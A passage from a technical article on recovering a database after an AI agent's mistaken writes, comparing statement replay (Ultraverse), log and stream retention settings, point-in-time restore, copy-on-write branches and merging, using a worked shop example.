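| Workload | Replaying everything in MariaDB | Ultraverse |
|---|---|---|
| TPC-C (warehouses and orders) | 84.6 hours | 8.5 hours |
| TATP (telephone subscribers) | 95.8 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 3.6 hours | 0.1 hours |
| SEATS (airline bookings) | 135.6 hours | 1.1 hours |
| ResourceStresser (artificial load) | 101.0 hours | 5.1 hours |
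| Invoice Ninja (invoices) | 120.2 hours | 0.3 hours |

Across the paper's tests, Ultraverse was roughly 10 to 700 times as fast. On the first five workloads, recording the dependencies and hashes during normal operation slowed the database by only 0.6% to 9.5%, and the dependency log needed 12 to 110 bytes per query.

Most of the speed comes from skipping unrelated queries, so the gain depends on how well the data divides into groups. With only ten warehouses in TPC-C, Ultraverse still replayed about a tenth of the queries. The shop's daily sales total row would connect everything and leave little to skip. The comparison also favours Ultraverse, since MariaDB replayed its transactions one at a time. Both systems started from a ready backup, so the times don't include restoring one.

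### What the replay needs to know

A replay should use the original statements rather than a row-based change stream. T4's event records that customer 7's credit went from 0 to 20. Applying that event again would set the credit to 20, a value that includes the agent's mistake. Running the statement `credit = credit + 20` on the correct credit of 100 would instead give 120. MySQL has an option to log the original statements alongside the row events.

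Even replaying the logged SQL may not give the right result. If the clerk's program did the addition itself and sent `credit = 20`, replaying that statement also produces 20. Similarly, the refund job's logged statement may only insert a refund of 60 for order 501, without the check that found the order cancelled. Replaying it would then create the refund again, although the order is open.

Ko and colleagues solve this with a web framework in which developers write the logic of each user request as SQL procedures, so Ultraverse can replay the decision as well as its result. They rewrote Invoice Ninja, an invoicing program, this way. Few companies will rewrite an existing application just to undo an agent's work.

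Newer tools require less rewriting of application code. *Ultraverse* (2025) translates existing code into SQL procedures and is 7.7 to 291 times as fast as the alternative, according to a machine-written summary of the paper. *R3* (Li, Kraft and colleagues, 2023), which is meant for developers, records how an application's transactions ran and can run changed code on the same past requests. The shop could use the same idea to see what its refund job would have done with the right data.

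### What replay would give the shop

Suppose the shop can replay the full logic of its programs. It removes T1 to T3 and runs T4, T5 and T6 again:

- T4 adds 20 to a credit of 100, which gives 120.
- T5 finds order 501 open and inserts no refund.
- T6 tries to insert a shipment for order 504. The order doesn't exist, so the foreign key check fails and the transaction aborts.
- T7 doesn't need a replay, because customer 9 has no connection with the agent's changes.

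| Row | After removing all marked transactions | After replaying them |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 7 | Credit 100 | Credit 120 |
| Customer 8 | Credit 40 | Credit 40 |
| Customer 9 | Credit 30 | Credit 30 |
| Order 501 | Open | Open |
| Order 502 | Open, total 25 | Open, total 25 |
| Order 504 | No row | No row |
| Refund for order 501 | No row | No row |
| Shipment for order 504 | No row | No row |

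The replay keeps the clerk's 20, which is right if it was a bonus but wrong if the clerk was replacing credit that was missing only because of the agent. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that Ultraverse "cannot replay a human mind". In their example, Alice had $200 and sent Bob $100. If a correction lowers her starting balance to $50, the replayed transfer fails for lack of funds, but Alice might not have tried to send that much. Ultraverse reuses the original inputs by default. An engineer can supply different ones, such as "send whatever is left", but can only guess what Alice would have done.

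The warehouse has the same problem. Without order 504, its staff might have packed order 502 that afternoon or waited until the next day, but the replay produces no shipment.

More seriously, the last two rows of the table are false. Customer 7 has received 60, and a parcel for order 504 may be on its way. The replay calculates what the database would contain if the agent had never run, and copying that result into the real database removes the shop's record of a payment it made. The payment provider keeps its own records, which a replay of the shop's database can't change. Ko and colleagues leave replay across several applications and databases to future work.

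The shop can still use the replay if it treats the result as a report. It should run the replay on a separate copy of the database, with no access to the payment provider or the email server. Otherwise, the programs may pay or email real customers again. Comparing the copy with the real database gives a short list of differences. The refund missing from the copy means the shop has paid out 60 that it didn't owe. Someone can then contact the customer and record the outcome in the real database.

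### Dependencies outside the database

All these methods can also miss dependent transactions. The refund job might run its SELECT in autocommit mode, hold the result in memory and insert the refund in a second transaction. Lomet's method ignores the first transaction because it wrote nothing, and the second contains only the insert. A foreign key from the refund to order 501 might make the database read the order while checking the key, but the purchasing program's quantity has no such key. The shop can keep a job's reads and writes together by giving each run its own identifier, much like an agent session, and treating the run as one unit.

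Data can also go untracked when it passes through a web page. A page can show a value from the database and send it back with the next request, and the database has no way to trace where that value came from. Ultraverse's framework handles this by marking every part of a page that displays data from the database and blocking input from those parts. But someone can still read a number on the screen and type it into an empty box, or mention it on the phone to a colleague who then changes a different record.

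Other AI agents create a similar gap that can last for hours. Lyu and colleagues explain that a value an agent has read stays in its context, the text the model works from, even after the database changes. Suppose a second agent reads order 501 as cancelled at 10:00, and the shop repairs the order at 11:00. At 14:00, the second agent offers customer 7 a discount as an apology for the cancellation. The transaction that records the discount reads only correct rows, so even a complete read log doesn't link it to anything the first agent wrote.

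The shop could treat as suspect everything an agent session writes after reading a damaged row. This will flag too many writes because agents read widely, but a person can review one session's writes fairly quickly. The tool-call records show which sessions read order 501. After the undo commits, the shop should end those sessions or send them the corrected values before letting them write again.

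## How long the logs and streams are kept

The shop can reverse a write only if the before-image still exists when someone generates the undo. It also needs the later events to check whether anyone has since changed the agent's rows. But most logs and streams were designed for replication, where a reader normally needs each change for only a few seconds, so their default settings delete old changes.

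### Default retention periods

| Store | Default | Main setting |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL WAL | Until a checkpoint, or longer if a slot or the archiver still needs it | `max_slot_wal_keep_size` |
| MySQL binlog | 30 days | `binlog_expire_logs_seconds` |
| Binlog on Amazon RDS for MySQL | 0 hours | `binlog retention hours` |
| Kafka topic | 7 days | `retention.ms` |
| SQL Server change tables | 3 days | `retention` in the cleanup job |
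| Oracle undo data | A target of 15 minutes | `UNDO_RETENTION` |
| Oracle flashback archive | Off | `RETENTION` |

**PostgreSQL.** At a checkpoint, the server makes sure all earlier changes have reached the data files. According to PostgreSQL's *30.5. WAL Configuration*, checkpoints happen every five minutes, or sooner if the log is about to exceed 1 GB. The server can then delete or reuse older log files, so without a replication slot T1 could be gone within minutes.

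An administrator can have the server copy each finished log file to an archive before deleting or reusing it. PostgreSQL's *26.3. Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains that archived files from before a backup are no longer needed to restore it. Many teams therefore delete them along with their older backups. Debezium can't read archived files directly because it receives changes from a running server, so the archive is mainly useful for restoring backups.

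**MySQL.** The 30-day limit exists to save disk space, as MySQL's *WL#10478* explains. The server removes expired files only when it starts or flushes the binlog, so a quiet server may keep them longer. An account with the `BINLOG_ADMIN` privilege can delete files earlier, according to MySQL's *15.4.1.1 PURGE BINARY LOGS Statement*. An agent trying to free disk space might do this, so its account shouldn't have that privilege.

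Managed services can have much shorter limits. AWS's *Setting and showing binary log configuration* gives the default for RDS for MySQL as NULL, which means zero hours. AWS's *Accessing MySQL binary logs* warns that RDS then deletes files as soon as possible, which leaves gaps for programs that download them. This command keeps them for a week:

```sql
CALL mysql.rds_set_configuration('binlog retention hours', 168);
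```

Amazon's Aurora MySQL has the same NULL default, but AWS describes its clean-up as "lazy", so the files may remain for a while. Google's Cloud SQL lets an administrator keep logs for up to 7 or 35 days, depending on the edition, according to Google Cloud's *Configure point-in-time recovery (PITR)*.

Conduktor's *retention.ms* lists Kafka's default retention time as 604,800,000 milliseconds, or seven days. A value of -1 removes the time limit, but a topic may also have a size limit. If it does, an agent that updates millions of rows can cause Kafka to delete older events early.

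**SQL Server.** Microsoft's built-in change data capture copies changes from the transaction log into change tables, with separate rows for the old and new values of each update. By default, a cleanup job runs at 2:00 every night and deletes entries more than three days old. If an agent makes a mistake on Friday at 18:00, the old values disappear early on Tuesday. This command extends the period to 90 days, expressed in minutes:

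```sql
EXEC sys.sp_cdc_change_job
  @job_type = N'cleanup', @retention = 129600;
```

**Oracle.** The 15 minutes are only a target. Oracle may keep undo data longer if it has room, or overwrite it sooner if running transactions need the space. An administrator can forbid early overwriting with `RETENTION GUARANTEE`, but new transactions may then fail when the undo space is full. For longer periods, a flashback archive saves old row versions of selected tables:

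```sql
CREATE FLASHBACK ARCHIVE shop_history
  TABLESPACE history RETENTION 1 YEAR;
ALTER TABLE customers FLASHBACK ARCHIVE shop_history;
```

The archive records only changes made after this command. The shop can query it for past rows, but it doesn't fill the `UNDO_SQL` column, so the shop would have to write the inverse statements itself. LogMiner can still generate them if the archived redo logs exist.

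### How a stalled replication slot fills the disk

PostgreSQL keeps log files for a slot's reader even if the reader has stopped. PostgreSQL's *19.6. Replication* shows that by default there is no limit on how much log a slot can retain. Suppose the server writes 2 GB of WAL an hour and has 100 GB of free disk space:

1. Debezium crashes on Friday at 18:00, and its slot stops advancing.
2. Checkpoints continue, but the server can't remove any log files from that position onwards.
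3. On Sunday at 20:00, after 50 hours, the disk is full and PostgreSQL shuts down. Committed transactions are safe, but the shop's database stays offline until someone frees some space.

An administrator can prevent this by setting `max_slot_wal_keep_size` to 50 GB. The slot then exceeds its limit on Saturday at 19:00, and at a later checkpoint the server removes files that Debezium still needs. The shop stays open all weekend, but on Monday the slot is unusable and Debezium can't read the changes it missed.

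PostgreSQL 18 added `idle_replication_slot_timeout`, which invalidates a slot after its reader has been disconnected for a set time. It is off by default. If the shop set it to one day, it would lose the slot on Saturday evening even if the disk had plenty of room. Where the shop needs the stream for reversal, it's better to leave this setting off and limit the size of the retained log instead.

In this example, the server writes 126 GB of WAL between Friday evening and Monday at 9:00. The shop therefore needs more disk space or somebody who can restart Debezium at the weekend. This query shows how much log each slot is holding:

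```sql
SELECT slot_name, active, inactive_since, wal_status,
       invalidation_reason,
       pg_size_pretty(pg_wal_lsn_diff(
         pg_current_wal_lsn(), restart_lsn)) AS wal_held
FROM pg_replication_slots;
```

PostgreSQL's *53.22. pg_replication_slots* explains the four values of `wal_status`. `reserved` is normal, and `extended` means the log has outgrown its usual size but the server still has the files. `unreserved` means the server will remove some needed files at the next checkpoint, but the slot can still recover if the reader catches up in time. `lost` means the slot is unusable.

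An alert should go off long before that. The shop's proxy could also block the agent's writes whenever the slot has been inactive for more than a few minutes. Clerks could keep working while the agent is blocked from making changes that the stream might miss.

A slot can also stop the server from deleting log files while Debezium is running. If an agent leaves a transaction open overnight, the server may have to keep the log from the start of that transaction. The log can also grow if Debezium's tables are quiet while another database on the same server is busy, because Debezium has no new events to confirm. The shop can prevent this by setting `heartbeat.interval.ms` and using `heartbeat.action.query` to make Debezium regularly update a small table in the database it captures. If the publication includes that table, each update gives Debezium a new event and lets it confirm a later position.

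Software updates are another possible cause. Recent PostgreSQL versions have an `output_plugin_libraries` setting, which by default allows only pgoutput and test_decoding. After an update, the server would refuse a reader that uses wal2json until an administrator adds that plugin to the list. Meanwhile, the reader's slot would keep accumulating log files.

PostgreSQL 19 adds a risk for servers with `wal_level` set to `replica`. It raises the effective level to `logical` when someone creates the first logical slot and lowers it again after the last one is dropped or invalidated. From then on, the log lacks the extra data that logical decoding needs, including the old values that `REPLICA IDENTITY FULL` adds. Keeping `wal_level` set to `logical` avoids this.

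MySQL doesn't hold binlog files for a disconnected reader. This makes the disk less likely to fill up, but a reader that is disconnected for longer than the retention period can't resume.

Even if the slot is healthy, Debezium can't read a transaction from it again once it has confirmed receipt.

### A new snapshot does not fill the gap

After losing its position, Debezium can start again with a new slot and a new snapshot. If `snapshot.mode` is `when_needed`, it takes the snapshot automatically when the log position it needs is no longer available. This suits a search index, which mostly needs current data, but a team that relies on the stream to reverse writes may not notice that changes are missing.

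Suppose the gap covers T1 to T7. The snapshot then contains these rows, all with the code `r`:

| Row | Last value before the gap | Value in the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 7 | Credit 100 | Credit 20 |
| Customer 8 | Credit 40 | Credit 90 |
| Customer 9 | Credit 10 | Credit 30 |
| Order 501 | Open | Cancelled |
| Order 502 | Open, total 25 | No event |
| Order 504 | No row | Open, total 35 |

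The snapshot also includes the refund and the shipment, but it contains no before-images, and its rows don't carry the agent's transaction numbers or session label. If the shop archived the earlier events, it can find what changed but not who changed it. Customer 9's credit looks as suspicious as customer 8's, although the agent never changed it.

Debezium missed the deletion of order 502, so programs that keep a copy of the table receive no event to remove the order and may show it as open indefinitely. After a gap, the shop should compare these copies with the snapshot and remove any rows that aren't in the snapshot.

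The archive should also record where each gap starts and ends. An undo generator can then block the reversal of any session that overlaps a gap, and a person can look for the missing values in a backup.

### How Kafka compaction removes old values

Apache Kafka's *Topic Configs* describes two clean-up policies. `delete`, the default, discards old sections of a topic when they reach a time or size limit. `compact` keeps the latest event for each key, however old it is. Teams often choose compaction for change streams because it lets a new reader rebuild the current table without reading years of updates.

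For customer 8, compaction would have this effect:

| Event | Before | After | Following compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | None | Credit 40 | Removed |
| T1 | Credit 40 | Credit 50 | Removed |
| T3 | Credit 50 | Credit 90 | Kept |

A generator that searches for the agent's changes finds only T3 and sets the credit to 50, although the correct value is 40. The statement passes its check because the current credit is 90, as expected. If the shop has Debezium's transaction events, their counts show that T1 is incomplete, and the generator can stop.

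Order 502 disappears completely. Debezium normally follows each delete event with a tombstone, an empty record with the same key. Compaction keeps the tombstone and removes the delete event, which held the order's old contents. By default, Kafka can remove the tombstone too after about a day.

A quick test may not show any of this because Kafka doesn't compact the section it is currently writing to, so the events can look complete for hours or days. Setting `min.compaction.lag.ms` guarantees a minimum time before compaction, but a separate archive is safer. If a search index needs a compacted topic, the shop can copy every event to the archive first.

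### How much storage does the shop need?

Suppose the shop's database makes 200 row changes a second around the clock, and each event takes 1 kilobyte with both images. That is 17.28 million events, or 17.28 GB, a day. Kafka often stores three copies of each event in case a server fails.

| Kept for | Events | One copy | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 121 million | 121 GB | 363 GB |
| 30 days | 518 million | 518 GB | 1.56 TB |
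| 90 days | 1.56 billion | 1.56 TB | 4.67 TB |

These figures leave out compression, which usually works well on repetitive JSON. But Debezium's JSON events can include a full description of the table's structure in every message, which may make a small event several times larger. The shop should measure a normal day's events before buying storage.

The retention period must be at least as long as

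*session length + time to notice the mistake + time to prepare the undo*

If a customer complains the next day, keeping events for a week is plenty. But suppose the agent ran on September 1 and an accountant finds the wrong credits 39 days later, on October 10, while closing September's books. If the shop then needs three days to check later transactions and agree on repairs, it must keep events for at least 42 days. MySQL's default of 30 days is too short, and 90 days leaves some room.

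Under PostgreSQL's default replica identity, 42 days may not be enough, because the event that recorded the old value may have occurred years earlier. An archived snapshot from shortly before the agent's session solves this if the archive also contains every change since that snapshot.

The shop needs to keep everyone's events from the start of the oldest session it may want to reverse. Keeping only the agent's events for longer would save space, but they wouldn't show that the clerk had changed customer 7's credit. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month, one copy of 90 days' events costs about $31 a month. For most shops, that's cheaper than deciding which events to leave out.

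### When is it safe to discard history?

Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, in their work on repairing databases after an attack, allow history to be discarded only up to a point believed to be free of bad effects. This is stricter than deleting everything after 90 days. An old mistake can still do harm, and programs may have copied its results into newer rows.

If the shop discarded T1 to T3 and kept T4 to T7, the refund in T5 would look like an ordinary refund for a cancelled order. Nothing in the remaining events would show that the agent had cancelled it.

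By setting a fixed retention period, the shop therefore assumes that someone will have found any serious mistake by the time it ends. The shop can support that assumption with checks. If the accountant has reconciled all credits and refunds up to September 30, the shop can reasonably discard the earlier events for those tables once any repairs are finished. But the reconciliation reveals little about customers' addresses, which may still be wrong. The shop should keep the address events until someone has checked the addresses, or accept the risk.

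### Archiving the stream with its schema history

The best solution is to copy the stream continuously to inexpensive storage in a separate account that the agent can't access. The database and Kafka then need to keep their logs only long enough to cover an outage of the copying program, and a week is a reasonable minimum.

The archive needs more than the row events:

- Debezium's transaction events, to check that each transaction is complete.
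- The session labels and tool-call records, to find the agent's transactions.
- A dated record of each table's replica identity, or MySQL's row image setting, to tell real nulls from missing values.
- The history of the tables' structures, to interpret the events.

Without a column's type, a program could mistake a date for an ordinary number, because Debezium's JSON may store September 1, 2026 as 20697. For MySQL, the archive should include Debezium's schema history topic. Kafka must not compact the original topic or delete its records after the usual seven days, because the connector needs all of it to restart. Debezium doesn't keep such a topic for PostgreSQL, so the shop should save its DDL log and a dated copy of the table definitions after every change to them.

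Old row values can include personal data that a customer has since asked the shop to delete. The archive therefore needs its own deletion procedure. The shop can encrypt each customer's values with a separate key and destroy that key when the data must be deleted, which avoids rewriting months of files.

Every few months, someone should pick an update and a deletion from near the start of the retention period and generate their undo statements on a test copy. This can reveal a missing file or an unreadable format while the original database may still have the data.

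## Row-level reversal, point-in-time restore and database branches compared

Undo statements change only the rows the agent touched, but they depend on a complete stream and on someone settling each conflict. Backups and database branches instead give the shop its entire database as it stood before T1. The shop can go back to that state, copy rows from it, or avoid the problem by having the agent work on a branch from the start.

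### Restoring the whole database

A point-in-time restore rebuilds a database as it stood at a chosen past moment from a backup and the transaction log. On PostgreSQL, the shop would do it like this:

1. Find the number of the agent's first transaction in the change stream. T1 is transaction 901.
2. Stop the server and replace its data files with a backup that finished before T1.
3. Tell the server where to find the archived log files and where to stop:

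```text
restore_command = 'cp /archive/%f "%p"'
recovery_target_xid = '901'
recovery_target_inclusive = off
```

4. Create an empty file called `recovery.signal` in the data directory and start the server. It replays the log from the time of the backup and pauses just before T1's commit.
5. Check the tables. If the target was too early, choose a later one and continue the replay. If it was too late, go back to step 2, because the replay only runs forwards.
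6. Run `SELECT pg_wal_replay_resume();` to end the recovery and open the database for writing.

The archived log must reach back to the start of the backup without a gap. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, this method can restore only the entire cluster, meaning all the databases on the server, so the shop can't use it to rewind the orders table alone.

The restore recovers everything the agent damaged, including dropped tables, and it needs no before-images. But it also removes T4 to T7, including the shop's only records of the refund and the parcel.

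Lomet and colleagues call this "de-committing" valid transactions, and it is their main argument against the method. A busy database can lose thousands of them. Staff often have to re-enter them by hand, and the results may differ. If the shop's database makes 200 row changes a second and someone notices the mistake after ten hours, a restore discards 7.2 million changes to undo six. The database is also offline while the server copies the backup and replays the log.

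A restore also disrupts the change stream. PostgreSQL backups normally leave out replication slots, so Debezium needs a new slot and a new snapshot. The restore produces no change events, so the search index may keep the agent's values until someone rebuilds it.

Restoring in place is still the best choice if the agent has wrecked most of the database and nobody has done useful work since.

### Restoring a copy and taking rows from it

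The usual compromise is to restore the backup on a second server and leave the real database running. *Restore data and time travel*, from the data platform company Databricks, gives the example of a table dropped at 10:23. An administrator can create a copy of the database as of 10:22, extract the missing data and merge it back.

The shop could make the old tables available in its current database under a schema called `before_agent`, using PostgreSQL's `postgres_fdw` extension. Restoring the deleted order then takes one statement:

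```sql
INSERT INTO orders
SELECT * FROM before_agent.orders WHERE id = 502;
```

Combining the stream with the copy also helps a team that forgot to set its tables to REPLICA IDENTITY FULL. The stream shows that the agent updated customer 7 but not that the old credit was 100, which has to come from the copy. The copy isn't enough alone either, because it doesn't show which rows the agent changed.

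The conflicts remain. The copy can't tell the shop whether customer 7 should now have 100 or 120.

The method can also be slow. Talius, Dhamankar and colleagues (2012) point out in *Transaction Log Based Application Error Recovery and Point In-Time Query* that the time and disk space it needs depend on the size of the database, even if the shop needs only one row. If the shop guesses the wrong moment to restore to, it may have to start again from the backup.

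### Reading the past from the log

Talius and his colleagues at Microsoft built a faster alternative into a prototype of SQL Server. It starts with the current database and works backwards through the log. Users can request a read-only snapshot as of a past time and run any query on it.

They first considered undoing whole transactions, as a rollback does, but rejected this for two reasons. Transactions that depend on each other must be undone in reverse order, so it is hard to undo only those that matter to a particular query. Within a single transaction, the server must also process the log records in sequence, even when the user needs only one row.

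The prototype instead undoes changes one page at a time. A page is the block of data that a database reads from disk in one go. Each page stores the log position of its latest change, and each log record points to the previous change to the same page. The server follows this chain backwards until it reaches the requested time. Suppose the shop's three customers share a page with this history:

| Log position | Change |
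|---|---|
| 110 | T1: customer 7's credit from 100 to 0 |
| 120 | T1: customer 8's credit from 40 to 50 |
| 150 | T3: customer 8's credit from 50 to 90 |
| 170 | T4: customer 7's credit from 0 to 20 |
| 190 | T7: customer 9's credit from 10 to 30 |

If someone queries the customers as of position 100, the server copies the current page and reverses all five changes, starting with the one at 190. The result is 100, 40 and 10. The server leaves the orders alone because the query doesn't need them. Reversing T4 and T7 does no harm because it happens on a separate copy that nobody writes to, so write conflicts don't arise until the shop copies a value back.

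The same method can recover a dropped table. The table's pages stay on disk until the server reuses them, and the prototype saves their old contents in the log before overwriting them. The user creates a snapshot from about the right time and checks that the table exists in it. If it doesn't, the user can quickly try an earlier time. The user then creates an empty table in the real database and fills it from the snapshot.

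Talius and colleagues tested the prototype on a 40 GB database that had written about 100 GB of log in 50 minutes. They compared the time to get an answer from the past with the time to restore a backup:

| Storage | Query through a snapshot | Restore from backup |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state disks | 5 to 18 seconds | About 12 to 26 minutes |
| Hard disks | 34 to 300 seconds | About 44 minutes |

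The test query read only a small part of the database, which suits this method. Talius and colleagues acknowledge that a restore becomes faster if the user needs a lot of data or the pages have changed very often. Querying the past also slows down other work. When they repeatedly queried data from five minutes earlier, throughput fell from 270,000 to 180,000 transactions a minute.

Oracle's `AS OF` queries similarly let users read past rows for as long as the undo data lasts. They are a convenient way for the shop to look up a few missing before-images.

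Delta Lake, a table format for large analytical datasets, keeps past versions of a table as sets of files. Databricks' *Delta Lake Time Travel Undoes What A Production Agent Already Wrote* recommends finding the last good version with `DESCRIBE HISTORY` and returning to it with `RESTORE TABLE`. `RESTORE TABLE` reverts the whole table, so restoring the customers table would also remove the clerk's 20. The page gives 30 days as the default retention for the history, but the old data may not last that long. Databricks' *Work with table history* advises using only the past seven days of history unless an administrator has extended both the log and the data retention.

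### How copy-on-write branches work

A copy-on-write branch is a separately writable version of a database that shares all unchanged data with its parent. Creating one is fast even for a very large database, because the system copies data only when someone changes it. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, describe how three products do this at different levels:

- **Neon**, a PostgreSQL hosting service, branches the log. A new branch marks a position in the parent's WAL and shares everything before it. Neon's storage servers rebuild a page for the branch by replaying the relevant log records. Each active branch also gets its own computing instance.
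- **Xata** runs unmodified PostgreSQL on storage that it divides into blocks. Each branch has an index of its blocks, which at first points to the parent's. A write copies the affected block, so a small update may copy much more data than it changes.
- **Dolt** stores tables in a tree whose nodes are identified by a hash of their contents. A branch is a pointer to the root of a tree. Changing customer 7's credit creates new nodes along the path from that row to the root, and the branches share the rest. To compare two branches, Dolt can skip any part of the tree where the hashes match.

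Branching from a past moment is a much faster way to get the separate copy described above. On Neon, this command gives the shop its database as of one second before T1:

```bash
neon branches create --name before-s42 \
  --parent 2026-09-01T09:59:59Z
```

The moment must lie within Neon's history window. Neon lists a limit of 6 hours on its free plan, 7 days on the next plan up and 30 days on the plan above that.

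Neon can also restore a branch in place within seconds, which avoids most of the outage but still loses later work. Neon's *Instant restore* warns that the restore is a complete overwrite, not a merge, and covers every database on the branch. Neon automatically saves the overwritten state as a backup branch, so the shop could look up T4 to T7 there and re-enter them. In Databricks' managed PostgreSQL service, a restore creates a new branch and leaves the original running, according to Databricks' *Point-in-time restore*.

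### How well do branches cope with agents?

An agent may use many branches, for example to try ten repairs and keep the best. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli et al., 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as people did. It doesn't explain how these were counted or over what period, so the figures are only a rough indication.

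Ang and colleagues built BranchBench to test this kind of use. In each step, a program creates a branch, changes some data, runs queries to evaluate the result and may then delete the branch. The benchmark has five workloads, each with a limit of two hours:

| Workload | What the agents do | Total steps | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Try out schema changes and test them | 100 | 25 | All |
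| Failure reproduction | Replay parts of the log to find the transaction that caused an error | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | Try different corrections and compare them | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search | Extend the most promising of many plans | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | Run many random futures from the same starting state | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

No system finished all five tests. Neon stopped creating branches when it reached its limit of 20 active branches. Dolt spent too long on reads, and in the simulation it failed to shut down properly, which left no final count. TigerData, another PostgreSQL host, completed only failure reproduction. Xata completed none, partly because the company switched off the researchers' access during testing. Ordinary PostgreSQL transactions could handle only failure reproduction and simulation, which discard each branch right after evaluating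 it.

Neon took up to 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and up to 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's, which the paper attributes to deepening branches and accumulating changes.

These ratios need some caution. *BranchBench* (Ang, Weldon and colleagues, 2026), a shorter workshop version, reports that the researchers used Neon's hosted service but ran Dolt on their own server, so Neon's times include network delays.

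The explanation for Dolt's slow reads is also doubtful, because adding branches did not slow reads on a single branch in one of the paper's own tests. DoltHub, the company behind Dolt, later found that Doltgres, the PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt, was ignoring an index and reading all 150,000 rows of a table to find about 100 (*BranchBench Performance Update*, 2026). Fixing this cut the query time from 1,032 to 1.58 milliseconds, within about 5% of PostgreSQL's.

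The 4,000-fold gap came from a different query, a join in the simulation workload. DoltHub admits in *BranchBench Database Benchmarking for Agentic Workflows* (2026) that there is "no good excuse" for a gap that large. After several fixes, the join was still about 18 times slower than on PostgreSQL. DoltHub has an obvious interest in the result, but the query plans and timings it published support its account.

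*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Neon used 43 times as much storage as Dolt when agents changed the schema heavily. The figure comes from BranchBench's software development workload, where Neon used 4.0 GB and Dolt used 93.1 MB. However, Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps, and its storage statistics start late and update only once an hour. In the failure reproduction workload, Neon reported no extra storage, while Dolt used 63.6 MB because it keeps the history of deleted branches. The shop therefore can't use the 43-fold difference to estimate its storage costs.

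The benchmark is a good reason for caution about running a thousand branches at once, but these products can comfortably support one branch per agent session.

### Giving the agent a branch to work on

A branch protects the shop only if the agent works on it from the start and someone checks the result before merging. Suppose the agent had run T1 to T3 on a branch. The refund job and the warehouse use the parent database, where order 501 is still open and order 504 doesn't exist, so they issue no refund and pack no parcel. The reviewer sees five changed rows, realizes that the agent misunderstood its task and deletes the branch, with nothing to undo in the parent database.

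If the reviewer misses the mistake and merges the branch, or if the agent writes directly to the parent, the changes become ordinary committed writes. The refund job can act on them at its next run, and the shop has to generate undo statements to reverse them. The shop can still create a branch from an earlier point in time to look up the old values, but this doesn't reverse any refund already issued.

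A branch also isolates only the database, so an agent with a live key for the payment provider can send a real refund while testing on a branch. The shop should give the agent test credentials for outside services and a database login that cannot reach the parent. The account that can delete branches and backups also needs protection, as the PocketOS incident showed.

The agent's own software may also fall out of sync with the database. Ang, Huang and colleagues give the example of a Python program that keeps a table's structure in memory. If the agent returns to an earlier database branch, the program still has the later branch's structure. Their research group is developing a tool called Checkpoint-lite that saves the files and running programs together with the database.

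### Merging into a parent that has changed

If the agent's work is good, its changes have to be applied to the parent branch, which customers and clerks have been using in the meantime. Many branching products offer little help with this. Databricks can update a child branch to match the parent's current state but not the reverse, and it recommends the usual migration tools for moving schema changes to the parent. According to Ang and colleagues, Dolt is the only production system they examined that has first-class support for both comparing and merging branches.

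Dolt merges cell by cell, comparing both branches with their common ancestor, the last version they shared. DoltHub's *Conflicts* explains that Dolt records any conflicts in a table such as `dolt_conflicts_customers`. Suppose the agent sets customer 7's credit to 0 on a branch while a clerk adds 20 on the parent:

| Version | Customer 7's credit |
|---|---|
| Common ancestor | 100 |
| Parent | 120 |
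| Agent's branch | 0 |

The reviewer can keep the parent's value, take the branch's or enter a different one. Schema changes can conflict too, for instance if both sides add a column with the same name but different types. A merge can also break a foreign key, and Dolt won't commit the result until someone fixes the violation.

Some merges go wrong without any conflict:

- The agent raises customer 8's credit from 40 to 50 on the branch, and a monthly bonus does the same on the parent. Both sides now have 50, so Dolt sees no disagreement. The correct credit is 60.
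- The agent cancels order 501 on the branch while the warehouse ships it from the parent. The changes are in different tables and merge cleanly, leaving a shipment for a cancelled order.

New ids can also conflict when using a PostgreSQL branch. The branch and its parent each have their own order counter, so both may create an order 504. Keeping both orders requires renumbering one and updating any rows that refer to it.

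If there is no merge function, the shop can capture the agent's changes on the branch as a change stream and run them on the parent as guarded statements. For T1's change to customer 8, the statement would be `UPDATE customers SET credit = 50 WHERE id = 8 AND credit = 40`. The checks are the same as for an undo, except that the statement matches the before-image and writes the after-image. This is easier with short-lived branches because the parent has less time to change.

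### Choosing a method

| | Undo statements | Restore in place | Separate copy of the past | Agent works on a branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Single columns or rows | The whole server, or one branch in Neon | Whatever the shop copies back | The whole branch, or selected changes |
| Downtime | None, but locks on the affected rows | Minutes to hours from a backup, seconds in Neon | None | None |
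| Later work by others | Kept, with conflicts to settle | Lost | Kept, with conflicts to settle | Kept, with possible conflicts at the merge |
| Dropped or emptied tables | Can't bring them back | Brings them back | Brings them back, without rows added later | The parent still has them |
| Main cost | Storing the stream and reviewing the undo | Re-entering lost work | Disk space, and a slow restore if there is no branching | Reviewing and merging |
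| Preparation | Full row images, session labels and an archive | A backup from before the mistake and an unbroken log | The same, or a long enough history window | A branch before the agent starts |

A branch is the safest choice for planned work that can wait for a review, such as correcting thousands of addresses. An agent that answers customers has to write to the live database, because its changes must take effect at once. Its mistakes usually affect a few rows, so undo statements suit it better. Both cases still need backups, because an agent may drop a table and the change stream may have gaps.

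### A procedure that combines them

Neon's *Use branches to restore instantly* recommends branching from just before an incident, exporting only the data needed and restoring it by hand. Adding the change stream and a rehearsal makes this much safer. Once T1 to T7 have committed, the shop could proceed as follows.

**1. Stop the damage from spreading.** End the agent's session, close its connections and pause the refund job and the warehouse program.

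**2. Create two branches.** `before-s42` starts from just before T1, and `rehearsal` starts from the present. If the database doesn't support branching, two restored backups also work, one replayed to just before T1 and the other to the latest available point. Neither branch should have access to the email server or the payment provider, because the rehearsal branch contains copies of any queued emails and payment requests.

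**3. Compare the past with the present.** With the old tables available under `before_agent`, this query on the rehearsal branch lists every customer whose credit has changed:

```sql
SELECT COALESCE(p.id, n.id) AS id,
       p.credit AS old_credit, n.credit AS current_credit
FROM before_agent.customers p
FULL JOIN customers n ON n.id = p.id
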